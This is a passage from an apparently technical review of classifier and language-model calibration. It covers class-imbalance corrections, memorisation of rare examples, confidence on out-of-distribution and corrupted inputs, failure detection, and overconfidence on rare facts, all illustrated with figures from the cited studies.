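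The correction is appropriate only if the frequencies change. If natterjacks are still 10% of the toads a user meets, only 31% of blurry striped toads are natterjacks, but the corrected model gives each one a probability of 0.8 of being a natterjack. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of harm in simulations of clinical risk models. In every scenario, uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as corrected ones. The corrected models overestimated risk, and recalibration could not always repair them.

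*Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (2023) instead assumes that P(y | x) stays the same when a long-tailed population becomes balanced. This assumption holds if every image can belong to only one class, but it is false for the blurry toads, where the probability that a striped toad is a natterjack rises from 0.31 to 0.8. The assumption behind prior correction is more natural for benchmarks that researchers make by deleting images class by class.

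### Learning from few examples

Prior correction changes how much weight a network gives to each class, but the network still lacks whatever it failed to learn from five photographs of a rare class.

In *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) found that classifiers systematically underestimated the probability of the rare class for its own members, even when overall calibration looked good. Part of this underestimation must come from sorting examples by their true class, since even a perfect model gives natterjacks in the clear photographs an average probability of only 0.645 of being natterjacks. As a remedy, Wallace and Dahabreh train many models on random samples in which both classes are equally common, then average the models' probabilities. Averaging makes estimates from few examples more stable, but balancing the samples changes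 the assumed class frequencies, with the risk that Carriero and colleagues describe.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* shows how a real learning failure arises. One of its simulations trains a max-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, on 10,000 examples, 15% of them from the rare class. Each example has 4,000 dimensions, enough for the classifier to separate the training examples perfectly. On new data, the logits of each class follow a bell curve that lies partly on the wrong side of the boundary. The training logits follow the same curve, except that every value short of the margin has moved up to it.

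More than half of the rare class's training examples had moved in this way, a much larger share than in the common class. The rare class therefore looks easy to recognise in the training data, and the errors appear only on new examples. The same pattern appeared in real data, including embeddings of 555 photographs of dogs and deer, 10% of which showed deer.

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a network often has to fit rare examples this closely. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in foliage. In a long-tailed mixture, many subpopulations contribute just one training example. A network memorises the label of such an example if it predicts the label correctly after training on the example but would probably get it wrong if it hadn't.

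Whether memorising helps depends on how common the subpopulation is:

1. If its frequency is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, the network will meet other members of it. Memorising the one example can improve accuracy on all of them.
2. If it is far rarer, the network will almost never meet another member, and memorising brings almost no benefit.
3. A single example does not reveal which of these is true. A network that ignores single examples to avoid the useless ones also loses the useful ones.

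Feldman calculates how much failing to fit rare examples raises the error rate when there are 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17%, or 8,500, are the only example of their subpopulation. Each of these that the network fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate on new data. With ten equally common classes, a network that did not memorise them would guess wrong on about 90% of them, adding about 7 percentage points to its error rate. The best possible error rate is about 15%.

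His results are about accuracy, but they suggest a reason for overconfidence. Fitting a single example pushes the network's confidence on it towards 1, and the network then gives similar new inputs high confidence based on one label. If that label is right for only 80% of them, the network cannot learn from the training data to lower its confidence to 0.8. This can also happen to rare subpopulations inside common classes, such as origami dogs, and prior correction does not help them because it uses only the size of the whole class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

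### What remains after prior correction

Differences in accuracy remain after logit adjustment. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with extra augmented images on CIFAR-100-LT, and accuracy was 62.4% on classes with many training examples and 26.1% on those with few. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), logit adjustment falls short on rare classes because it assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and testing. That assumption is true of the photographs in a randomly thinned dataset, but five photographs are too few for a network to learn what a class looks like.

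A better estimate of the class frequencies improves accuracy only a little. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training counts with the frequencies implied by the network's average predictions. This raised the accuracy of several existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist.

The two-stage networks that Zhong and colleagues tested provide the most useful figures on calibration. The first stage trains the whole network on the long-tailed data. The second freezes the part that produces the embedding and adjusts the last layer while sampling all classes equally often. Some networks learn new weights for this layer (cRT), and others only rescale the weights of each class (LWS). Balanced sampling, like prior correction, is meant to correct for wrong class frequencies, so if those were the only problem, these networks should be roughly calibrated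 on a balanced test set.

On ImageNet-LT, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.137, compared with 0.090 for cRT and 0.049 for LWS. The second stage therefore removed about a third of the calibration error with cRT and nearly two thirds with LWS. The ECE with LWS is within the range of 0.021 to 0.078 found for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet in the audit by input atypicality.

Much more calibration error remained on CIFAR-100-LT. After the second stage, a network using LWS had an ECE of 0.363 at a ratio of 100 to 1, and still 0.275 at 10 to 1. Balanced sampling shows the network the same five photographs of the rarest class more often but adds no new ones. Wrong class frequencies therefore don't seem to explain most of the overconfidence on this dataset, although LWS is a limited correction and the small training set may also contribute.

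Softer training labels reduced the calibration error. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, lowered the ECE at 100 to 1 from 0.363 to 0.225. Zhong and colleagues' full method lowered it to 0.048. It includes label-aware smoothing, which reduces the target probability from 1, with the largest reduction for common classes. They argue that common classes need this more because training gives them larger weights. But Menon and colleagues found that the link between class frequency and weight size depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, a popular alternative to the algorithm Zhong and colleagues used, the weights were either unrelated to class frequency or smaller for common classes.

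Later work also points to general overfitting. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) trains on images that mix the features of different classes. This gave better accuracy and ECE on long-tailed datasets than earlier versions of mixup, though the method has no component designed for rare classes. Recalibration after training seems less dependable. In the 2026 tests of *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, most competing methods became much worse as class imbalance rose from 10:1 to 100:1.

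Long-tailed training doesn't always lead to overconfidence. On iNaturalist, Zhong and colleagues' LWS network with mixup was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094, and so was their full method, with an ECE of 0.077. A network can also have a low ECE without being accurate. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026), several networks trained on artificial data with a ratio of 30 to 1 had a small ECE but a balanced accuracy of only about 0.16 on ten classes. They gave all classes nearly equal probabilities, so their low confidence matched their low accuracy.

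These overall figures don't show whether the remaining overconfidence is worse for rare classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a network trained with progressive balancing, which adjusts for class imbalance during training. On the rarest fifth of ImageNet-LT, its ECE was 0.236 instead of 0.324, and their recalibration method, which fits an offset for each class, reduced the ECE further. But the network's accuracy on those classes was still only 0.224, so sorting by true class probably exaggerates the remaining gap. A fairer test would apply prior correction first, then compare predictions of rare and common classes made with equal confidence.

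## Tests on inputs from outside the training distribution

Rare classes in a long-tailed dataset have few training examples, but a classifier may also be given inputs unlike any it was trained on, such as a new species or a familiar one seen through fog. Overconfidence is not always worst on these inputs, as it would be if it simply grew with rarity. In experiments, networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and whether they are still overconfident depends on how far their accuracy falls compared with their confidence.

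### Confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that such a classifier becomes almost certain of its answer if an input moves far enough in nearly any direction (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018).

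An invented network with a single input shows why. It tells cats from dogs by their weight x in kilograms, and its logit for "dog" minus its logit for "cat" is

z(x) = −2 + 0.5 × max(0, x − 4) − 0.4 × max(0, x − 14)

The graph of z has three straight pieces. It is flat up to 4 kg, rises by 0.5 per kilogram up to 14 kg, and rises by 0.1 per kilogram after that. At 14 kg, z is 3 and the confidence in "dog" is 0.95. At 30 kg, the weight of the heaviest animal in the training data, the confidence is 0.99. Beyond that weight z keeps rising at the same rate, so the network classifies a 100 kg calf as a dog with a confidence of 0.99999.

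The general proof has the same structure:

1. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so it divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. The regions are convex, so an input that moves along a straight line cannot leave a region and come back to it. It must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

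The argument fails only where the logits of two classes change at exactly the same rates, as on the flat piece below 4 kg. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by T slows their growth without stopping it. By contrast, a radial basis function network computes its logits from distances to the training examples. The influence of each example fades with distance, so every class gets about the same probability when an input is far from all of them.

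Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a version of it by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

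Those scaled-up images are artificial. The same networks were less confident on unscaled images from outside the training distribution than on their own test sets. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its test photographs, 0.80 on house numbers, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Almost every answer on the outside images is wrong, so nearly all of the remaining confidence is overconfidence. Confidence fell less for noise than for CIFAR-100's photographs of other animals and objects, although noise looks much less like the training data.

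### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed a general rule for this fall in confidence. They hypothesised that predictions move towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become less like the training data. This solution is the one answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes each gets a probability of 0.1.

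Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets of images and text. The shifted inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, blurred faces and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data and averaged the probability it gave to the correct source. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier always succeeds. The networks' predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three training losses. The evidence from text is weaker, because they kept only the shifted Amazon reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

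They explain the drift as follows:

1. Training leaves each layer responsive mainly to a small set of directions, the ones in which the features of training inputs lie.
2. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the layer's weights pass on less of them.
3. The loss adds up from layer to layer, and the last layers receive only a weak signal.
4. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, and these add up to roughly the optimal constant solution.

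The logits 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad gave "cat" a confidence of 0.84. If the signal shrinks to half, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63. At a tenth of the signal, the confidence is 0.39, close to the one third that the constant answer would give each of three equally common classes. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also proved, for simplified deep networks, that features outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs.

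This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks, in which Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction and increase its length, strengthening the signal without limit. Kang and colleagues instead cap the length of inputs in their proof and consider unfamiliar directions. Fog or blur changes a photograph's direction much more than its length.

Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Kang and colleagues altered digits to make a network misclassify them, and the altered digits produced stronger features than the originals and predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise had a similar effect on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The predicted age rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the network responded to uneven texture as it does to wrinkles.

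The constant answer is cautious only if the classes are about equally common. A network trained on 90% common toads and 10% natterjacks would drift towards "common toad" with 0.9 confidence, so this drift could cause overconfidence on long-tailed data.

A different training target can make the constant prediction more useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every class, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward when the signal is weak. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier.

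### Corrupted images

Researchers usually test whether confidence falls as far as accuracy by applying blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to standard test photographs at five strengths, as in ImageNet-C. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports such tests on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption got stronger. A temperature fitted on clean images gave a low ECE under weak corruption but a much higher one under strong corruption. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

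*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. As images were corrupted more heavily, calibration worsened more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions, than in the other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on photographs that differed from the training data.

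For newer models, the trend in ECE has reversed. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they tested the models with 19 kinds of corruption, ECE fell as the corruption got stronger, while that of older models rose. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test set, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

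Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models, though less in the newer ones. This can reduce the calibration error of a newer model that starts out underconfident. Suppose corruption lowers a model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.70 and its average confidence from 0.77 to 0.66. Its calibration error shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04 because its confidence falls by less than its accuracy, and the same effect makes an older model overconfident.

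It also explains how recalibration can backfire. Temperature scaling raises an underconfident model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, which removes the margin that would have protected it from overconfidence under corruption. At the two highest corruption strengths, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

The newer models' advantage did not carry over to medical images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with the strength of the corruption. They attribute the models' robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. If so, corrupted ImageNet photographs may be more familiar to these models than researchers assume when they use the standard tests.

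In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested real changes of hospital, scanner, population or location instead of artificial corruption. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including mammography and the identification of wild animals. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under these shifts than models trained from scratch. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten images already there, also improved calibration under shift but often made it worse on ordinary test data. Adjusting each input's temperature by its distance from the training data greatly improved calibration on mammograms, had little effect on many other tasks and sometimes made it worse on tissue slides.

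Different corruptions can also lead to different kinds of failure. *Predicted Class Correction* gives each image a prediction set, which contains every label whose score passes a threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets the thresholds on clean photographs and applies them to ImageNet-C. If no label passes, the set is empty and the model in effect abstains. The last column below follows from the other two, since any remaining set must contain only wrong labels:

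| Corruption at the highest strength | Empty set | Right label included | Only wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 0.757 | 0.053 | 0.190 |
| Defocus blur | 0.497 | 0.229 | 0.274 |
| Fog | 0.264 | 0.360 | 0.376 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.164 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The model's prediction sets included the right label least often on low-contrast images, but the model mostly abstained on them. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, produced more sets with the right label than low contrast did, but also three times as many with only wrong labels. Low contrast weakens the whole signal, as in the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe, whereas a warped image may still have strong features that point to the wrong class.

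Networks can respond too little to corrupted inputs if their embeddings hardly change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models on corrupted satellite images, and those whose embeddings changed least tended to be the most overconfident. But Panopticon had fairly stable embeddings and the lowest overconfidence of all the models, at 0.03.

### Unseen subtypes of known classes

A clear photograph can still fall outside the training distribution if it shows something new. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some of their subtypes, then tested them on subtypes absent from the training data. The correct label was still one the networks had been trained on, since a new breed of dog is still a dog. Unseen subtypes are the extreme case of the rare subpopulations within common classes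 that Feldman studied.

They used five datasets and five network designs, and trained every network in the main experiment from scratch. On ImageNet-25, for example, the networks learned 25 categories from 383 subtypes and then met 3,872 new ones. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have only two seen and two unseen subtypes per category, and iNaturalist-25 has 3,427 species of each kind. The results for ResNet-50 were:

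| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | ECE, seen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.910 | 0.607 | 0.934 | 0.823 | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| Living-17 | 0.892 | 0.568 | 0.934 | 0.844 | 0.045 | 0.276 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.840 | 0.453 | 0.881 | 0.718 | 0.044 | 0.265 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.103 | 0.193 |

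Confidence fell much less than accuracy in every row, and the other designs showed the same pattern. The categories are equally frequent in the seen and unseen test sets, so these results are free of the distortion from unequal class frequencies that complicates the experiments with rare classes.

Kang and colleagues also used Living-17 and Nonliving-26, among other datasets, as evidence that predictions drift towards the cautious constant. In both studies, confidence fell on unseen subtypes. However, a ResNet-18's confidence on Living-17 fell by only 8 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 29.

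Su and colleagues corrupted photographs of the seen subtypes just enough to lower accuracy as much as new subtypes did. Averaged over the four datasets in the table, corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points, while new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by about 30 points in both cases, but confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption and 10.8 on new subtypes. Overconfidence therefore grew by roughly 12 points under corruption and 20 on new subtypes.

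Temperature scaling fitted to seen subtypes only reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes from 0.217 to 0.178 on ImageNet-25 and from 0.193 to 0.083 on iNaturalist-25, where the ECE on seen subtypes was 0.014 after scaling. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes would close most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which inputs are new.

Mahalanobis distance, an atypicality score, was higher for a photograph of an unseen subtype than for one of a seen subtype only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which the network places new dog breeds among familiar ones. When they used embeddings from a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, the figure rose from 45% to 75% on ImageNet-25. ECE still rose by 0.128 from seen to unseen subtypes, compared with 0.192 with the original embeddings.

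The variety of the training data predicted overconfidence better. Across the 25 ImageNet categories, networks that had seen more subtypes in training were less overconfident on new ones, with a rank correlation of −0.82. After training on 117 kinds of dog, for example, the network stayed calibrated on new kinds. Su and colleagues also raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed. ECE then rose by 0.23 on unseen subtypes instead of 0.31, which suggests that variety matters, not just the amount of data.

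### Finding errors by confidence or by distance

A user may also want to know which answers to discard. This requires a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones, but the score need not be calibrated. Researchers measure the ranking's quality by the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. They keep only the highest-ranked answers, compute the error rate among them and average this rate over all cut-offs. If one of four answers is wrong and ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong answer ranks last, the AURC is 0.063.

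Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared plain softmax confidence with many other scores. They tested the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives the AURC for the version trained on CIFAR-100, and lower values are better:

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.014 | 0.021 |
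| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unseen subtypes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

On every dataset, confidence was better than distance at detecting errors when the right answer was among the known classes. Distance was better on most, but not all, of the tests with new classes, where every answer is wrong and so detecting an error amounts to detecting an image from a new class.

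Newer work has not overturned this result. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones based on the logits, and no single score was best throughout a benchmark of medical images under shift. But confidence is not a reliable guide either. In tests by Su and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones much less well on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, and temperature scaling cannot fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence.

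At first sight this conflicts with the audits, in which distance predicted overconfidence at equal confidence. An invented example shows that both can be true. Four groups of equal size differ in confidence and in distance from the training data:

| Confidence | Distance | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Near | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Far | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | Near | 0.60 | 0 |
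| 0.60 | Far | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Of the two measures, only distance predicts overconfidence here, and it does so perfectly. But keeping the more confident half of the answers gives an error rate of 10%, compared with 22.5% for keeping the half whose inputs are nearest the training data. Most of the variation in accuracy comes from how hard the inputs are, which affects confidence but not distance. *VOLTA* (2026) similarly notes that the Mahalanobis distance detects anomalies using information that isn't useful for classification.

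Distance is still useful for correcting confidence. A user who keeps only a quarter of the answers could choose the near ones among those with a confidence of 0.95, which would lower the error rate from 10% to 5%. Jaeger and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance gave competitive calibration once they converted it into a probability, although it ranked errors poorly.

### When unfamiliar inputs get cautious answers

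Overconfidence depends on how an input differs from the training data, and does not grow steadily with unfamiliarity. Confidence falls most when an input weakens the features the network relies on, as low contrast and blur do, although in older models accuracy still falls further. Confidence falls less when an image is clear but its content is new. Unseen subtypes of known classes cause more overconfidence than corruption that lowers accuracy by the same amount, even though they can look entirely typical in the network's embedding. Images from classes outside the training set usually get lower confidence than familiar images, but even a confidence of 0.5 is far too high because every available answer is wrong. Inputs that strengthen the features, such as scaled-up noise or images designed to fool the network, can push confidence close to 1.

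A distance score computed from the same network is least likely to help with unseen subtypes, because the network's embedding doesn't separate them from known ones. Pretraining on more varied images helps by giving the network features that distinguish the two.

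## Language models and rare text or facts

A language model can reply with any text, whereas an image classifier picks one label from a fixed set. The right answer may be stated in thousands of the language model's training documents, in one or in none. "Rare" can therefore describe the prompt, the answer or the fact that links them.

### Prompts, answers and facts

A prompt is unusual if the model gives its text a low probability. An answer is uncommon if the thing it names seldom appears in the training data. A fact is rare if few documents state it, even if many mention the people or places involved.

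Suppose someone asks where a little-known basketball player was born, and the answer is Chicago. The wording is ordinary and Chicago is a common answer, but perhaps only two documents state the fact. A badly misspelt question about the capital of France is an unusual prompt, but a great many documents state the fact it asks about. Funafuti, the capital of Tuvalu, is an uncommon answer, but most descriptions of Tuvalu include it.

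Unusual prompts correspond to atypical inputs, and uncommon answers correspond to rare classes. A rare fact is most like a subpopulation with a single training example, a case Feldman analysed.

As with classes, it matters whether rarity is measured by the true answer or the predicted one. If a model tends to output "Chicago" whenever it has not learned a player's birthplace, it may be overconfident each time. Sorting by the true answer would link this overconfidence to uncommon answers, such as small towns, while sorting by the model's answer would link it to a common one.

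### Unusual prompts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested unusual prompts in 2023 with Alpaca-7B, a small and by now very old model. It sorted film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB), news items into four categories (AG News), and questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number (TREC). They computed its confidence by applying softmax to the logits of the first token of each label. They then ranked the prompts by summed negative log-likelihood and cut the ranking into quarters:

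| Task | Measure | Most typical quarter | Second | Third | Least typical quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Accuracy | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| | ECE | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| AG News | Accuracy | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| | ECE | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| TREC | Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.680 | 0.592 | 0.544 |
| | ECE | 0.139 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.207 |

Accuracy fell at every step on all three tasks, but ECE rose steadily only on IMDB. On AG News, ECE dipped, then ended slightly higher than it began, and on TREC it peaked in the third quarter.

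The TREC figures are noisy. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/125, so each quarter apparently contained 125 questions. With so few, even a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09 if its confidences were spread evenly over the bins.

On IMDB, the model was also less confident on atypical reviews. A group's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so average confidence was at least 0.864 in the most typical quarter and at most 0.819 in the least typical one. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its confidence fell 9 points, from 0.910 to 0.819, while its accuracy fell 13. The 4-point difference may reflect the reviews' length rather than their rarity, because a summed likelihood makes long texts look atypical.

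Yuksekgonul and colleagues then applied their recalibration method, which combines a fitted score for each class with a temperature that varies with atypicality. The method lowered ECE in every quarter of all three tasks and raised accuracy from 0.544 to 0.696 in the least typical quarter of TREC.

Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so the gain must come from the class scores. They correct a general preference for some labels, which a model can have on any prompt. On TREC, accuracy rose by 15.2 points in both the most and least typical quarters. On IMDB, the gain grew from 4.0 points in the most typical quarter to 12.7 in the least typical, but the least typical quarter also had more than twice as many errors to correct.

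The table of results compares the method only with no correction and with content-free calibration. Content-free calibration estimates a model's bias toward each label by replacing the text in prompts with placeholders such as "N/A". It needs no labelled examples, whereas the method fits its class scores to half of the test set. Comparing the method with a version that uses class scores and one temperature for all prompts would show how much atypicality itself contributed.

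### Training frequency and accuracy

Early research on rare facts measured accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and over 55% of questions with 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, its accuracy on those questions fell. This makes it unlikely that rare facts are harder only for some reason unrelated to their rarity.

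*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia page views instead of document counts to measure how well known a subject is. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on questions about famous subjects. Letting a model look up relevant text helped most when the subject was obscure.

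*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of uncommon answers on accuracy by having GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter was shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer, so results about uncommon answers don't necessarily carry over to unusual prompts.

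None of these results demonstrates overconfidence. If BLOOM had a confidence of 0.25 on the questions with ten documents, it was calibrated on them.

### Confidence on rare facts

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also measured confidence, and most found that it falls too little as text or facts become rarer. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about less popular knowledge. It adds that people often ask a model about obscure subjects because they cannot check the answer themselves. The individual studies differ a lot in how well they isolate rarity from other factors.

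*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested language models that recommended products and stated their confidence. A recommendation counted as a success if the product existed in the catalogue. The test sorted users by the popularity of the product that the model was supposed to predict. From popular to obscure Amazon products, the success rate fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude. Average confidence hardly changed, so overconfidence grew by about 24 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Overconfidence also grew on Yelp, a collection of local businesses, but by less.

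This result largely avoids the problem of sorting by true class. A model could succeed by naming any product in the catalogue, not just the obscure one, so a preference for popular products would not have lowered its success rate.

Sorting by true class is more of a problem in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), where models diagnosed rare diseases. A model with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.42 on the less rare diseases and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Without a retrieval system, the models ranked the correct disease first in at most about 5% of ultra-rare cases, so nearly all of the 0.73 must be overconfidence. But, as with the natterjacks, even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident on rare cases when they are sorted by true class.

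The same experiment shows that a confidence score's calibration on rare cases can be a poor guide to how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's AUROC was 0.79 on less rare diseases and 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. On the ultra-rare diseases, a user who kept only the answers with the highest scores would have kept mostly wrong ones. The confidence the model stated in words still had an AUROC of 0.905 on ultra-rare cases, though this figure depends on a small number of right answers.

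In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions, measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views, and grouped the results by the popularity of the option the model chose. Confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 across the groups, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices to 0.03 for famous ones. On these figures, the models were more overconfident when they chose popular options.

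Much of that fall may come from the design of the test. In several settings, Abdallah and colleagues made every wrong option more popular than the right one, so the most famous option was always wrong. A model that guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time overall, but never when it picked the most famous option. Changing the popularity of the wrong options made little difference to some models. Llama-3-8B got 44.9% right with randomly chosen wrong options, 45.5% with famous ones and 44.9% with obscure ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy varied more, at 65.1%, 58.7% and 67.3% respectively, but the test recorded only that model's answers, not its confidence.

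### Rarity at equal confidence

The audits of image classifiers compared common and rare photographs at equal confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, come closest to this for language models. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. They also recorded three measures of frequency:

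- the popularity of the film, song or player, which they counted by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it
- the popularity of the answer the model gave
- co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia pages that mention both

The models were very overconfident. On test sets with roughly balanced numbers of right and wrong answers, their ECE was 0.356, and their average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the confidence alone whether an answer was right, which lowered ECE to 0.052. With the frequency measures as additional inputs, ECE was between 0.050 and 0.054.

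Frequency can still be informative, because opposite errors on common and rare facts can cancel in ECE. With co-occurrence, AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.877 and the average squared error fell from 0.158 to 0.123. Since calibration hardly changed, most of that 0.035 drop must be grouping loss, the variation in accuracy among answers of equal confidence. The drop corresponds to a typical deviation of √0.035, or about 19 percentage points. On test sets with the original proportion of right answers, the error fell by 0.022, which corresponds to 15 points.

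So at equal confidence, answers that rarely appear with the subject of the question are wrong much more often. But co-occurrence is a doubtful measure of rarity, because Ni and colleagues counted it for the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. A film's actual director is nearly always mentioned on the same Wikipedia page as the film, while most other directors are not, so a count of 0 may just mean that the answer is false. The network would then be checking facts against Wikipedia, which is useful but different from predicting overconfidence from rarity.

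The popularity of the subject (the film, song or player) avoids this problem because it is the same whatever the model answers, but in these tests it added very little to the information in the model's confidence. With confidence alone, the network correctly decided whether to accept or reject an answer 77.1% of the time. The popularity of the subject raised this to 77.9%, the popularity of the answer to 78.7%, and co-occurrence to 82.6%.

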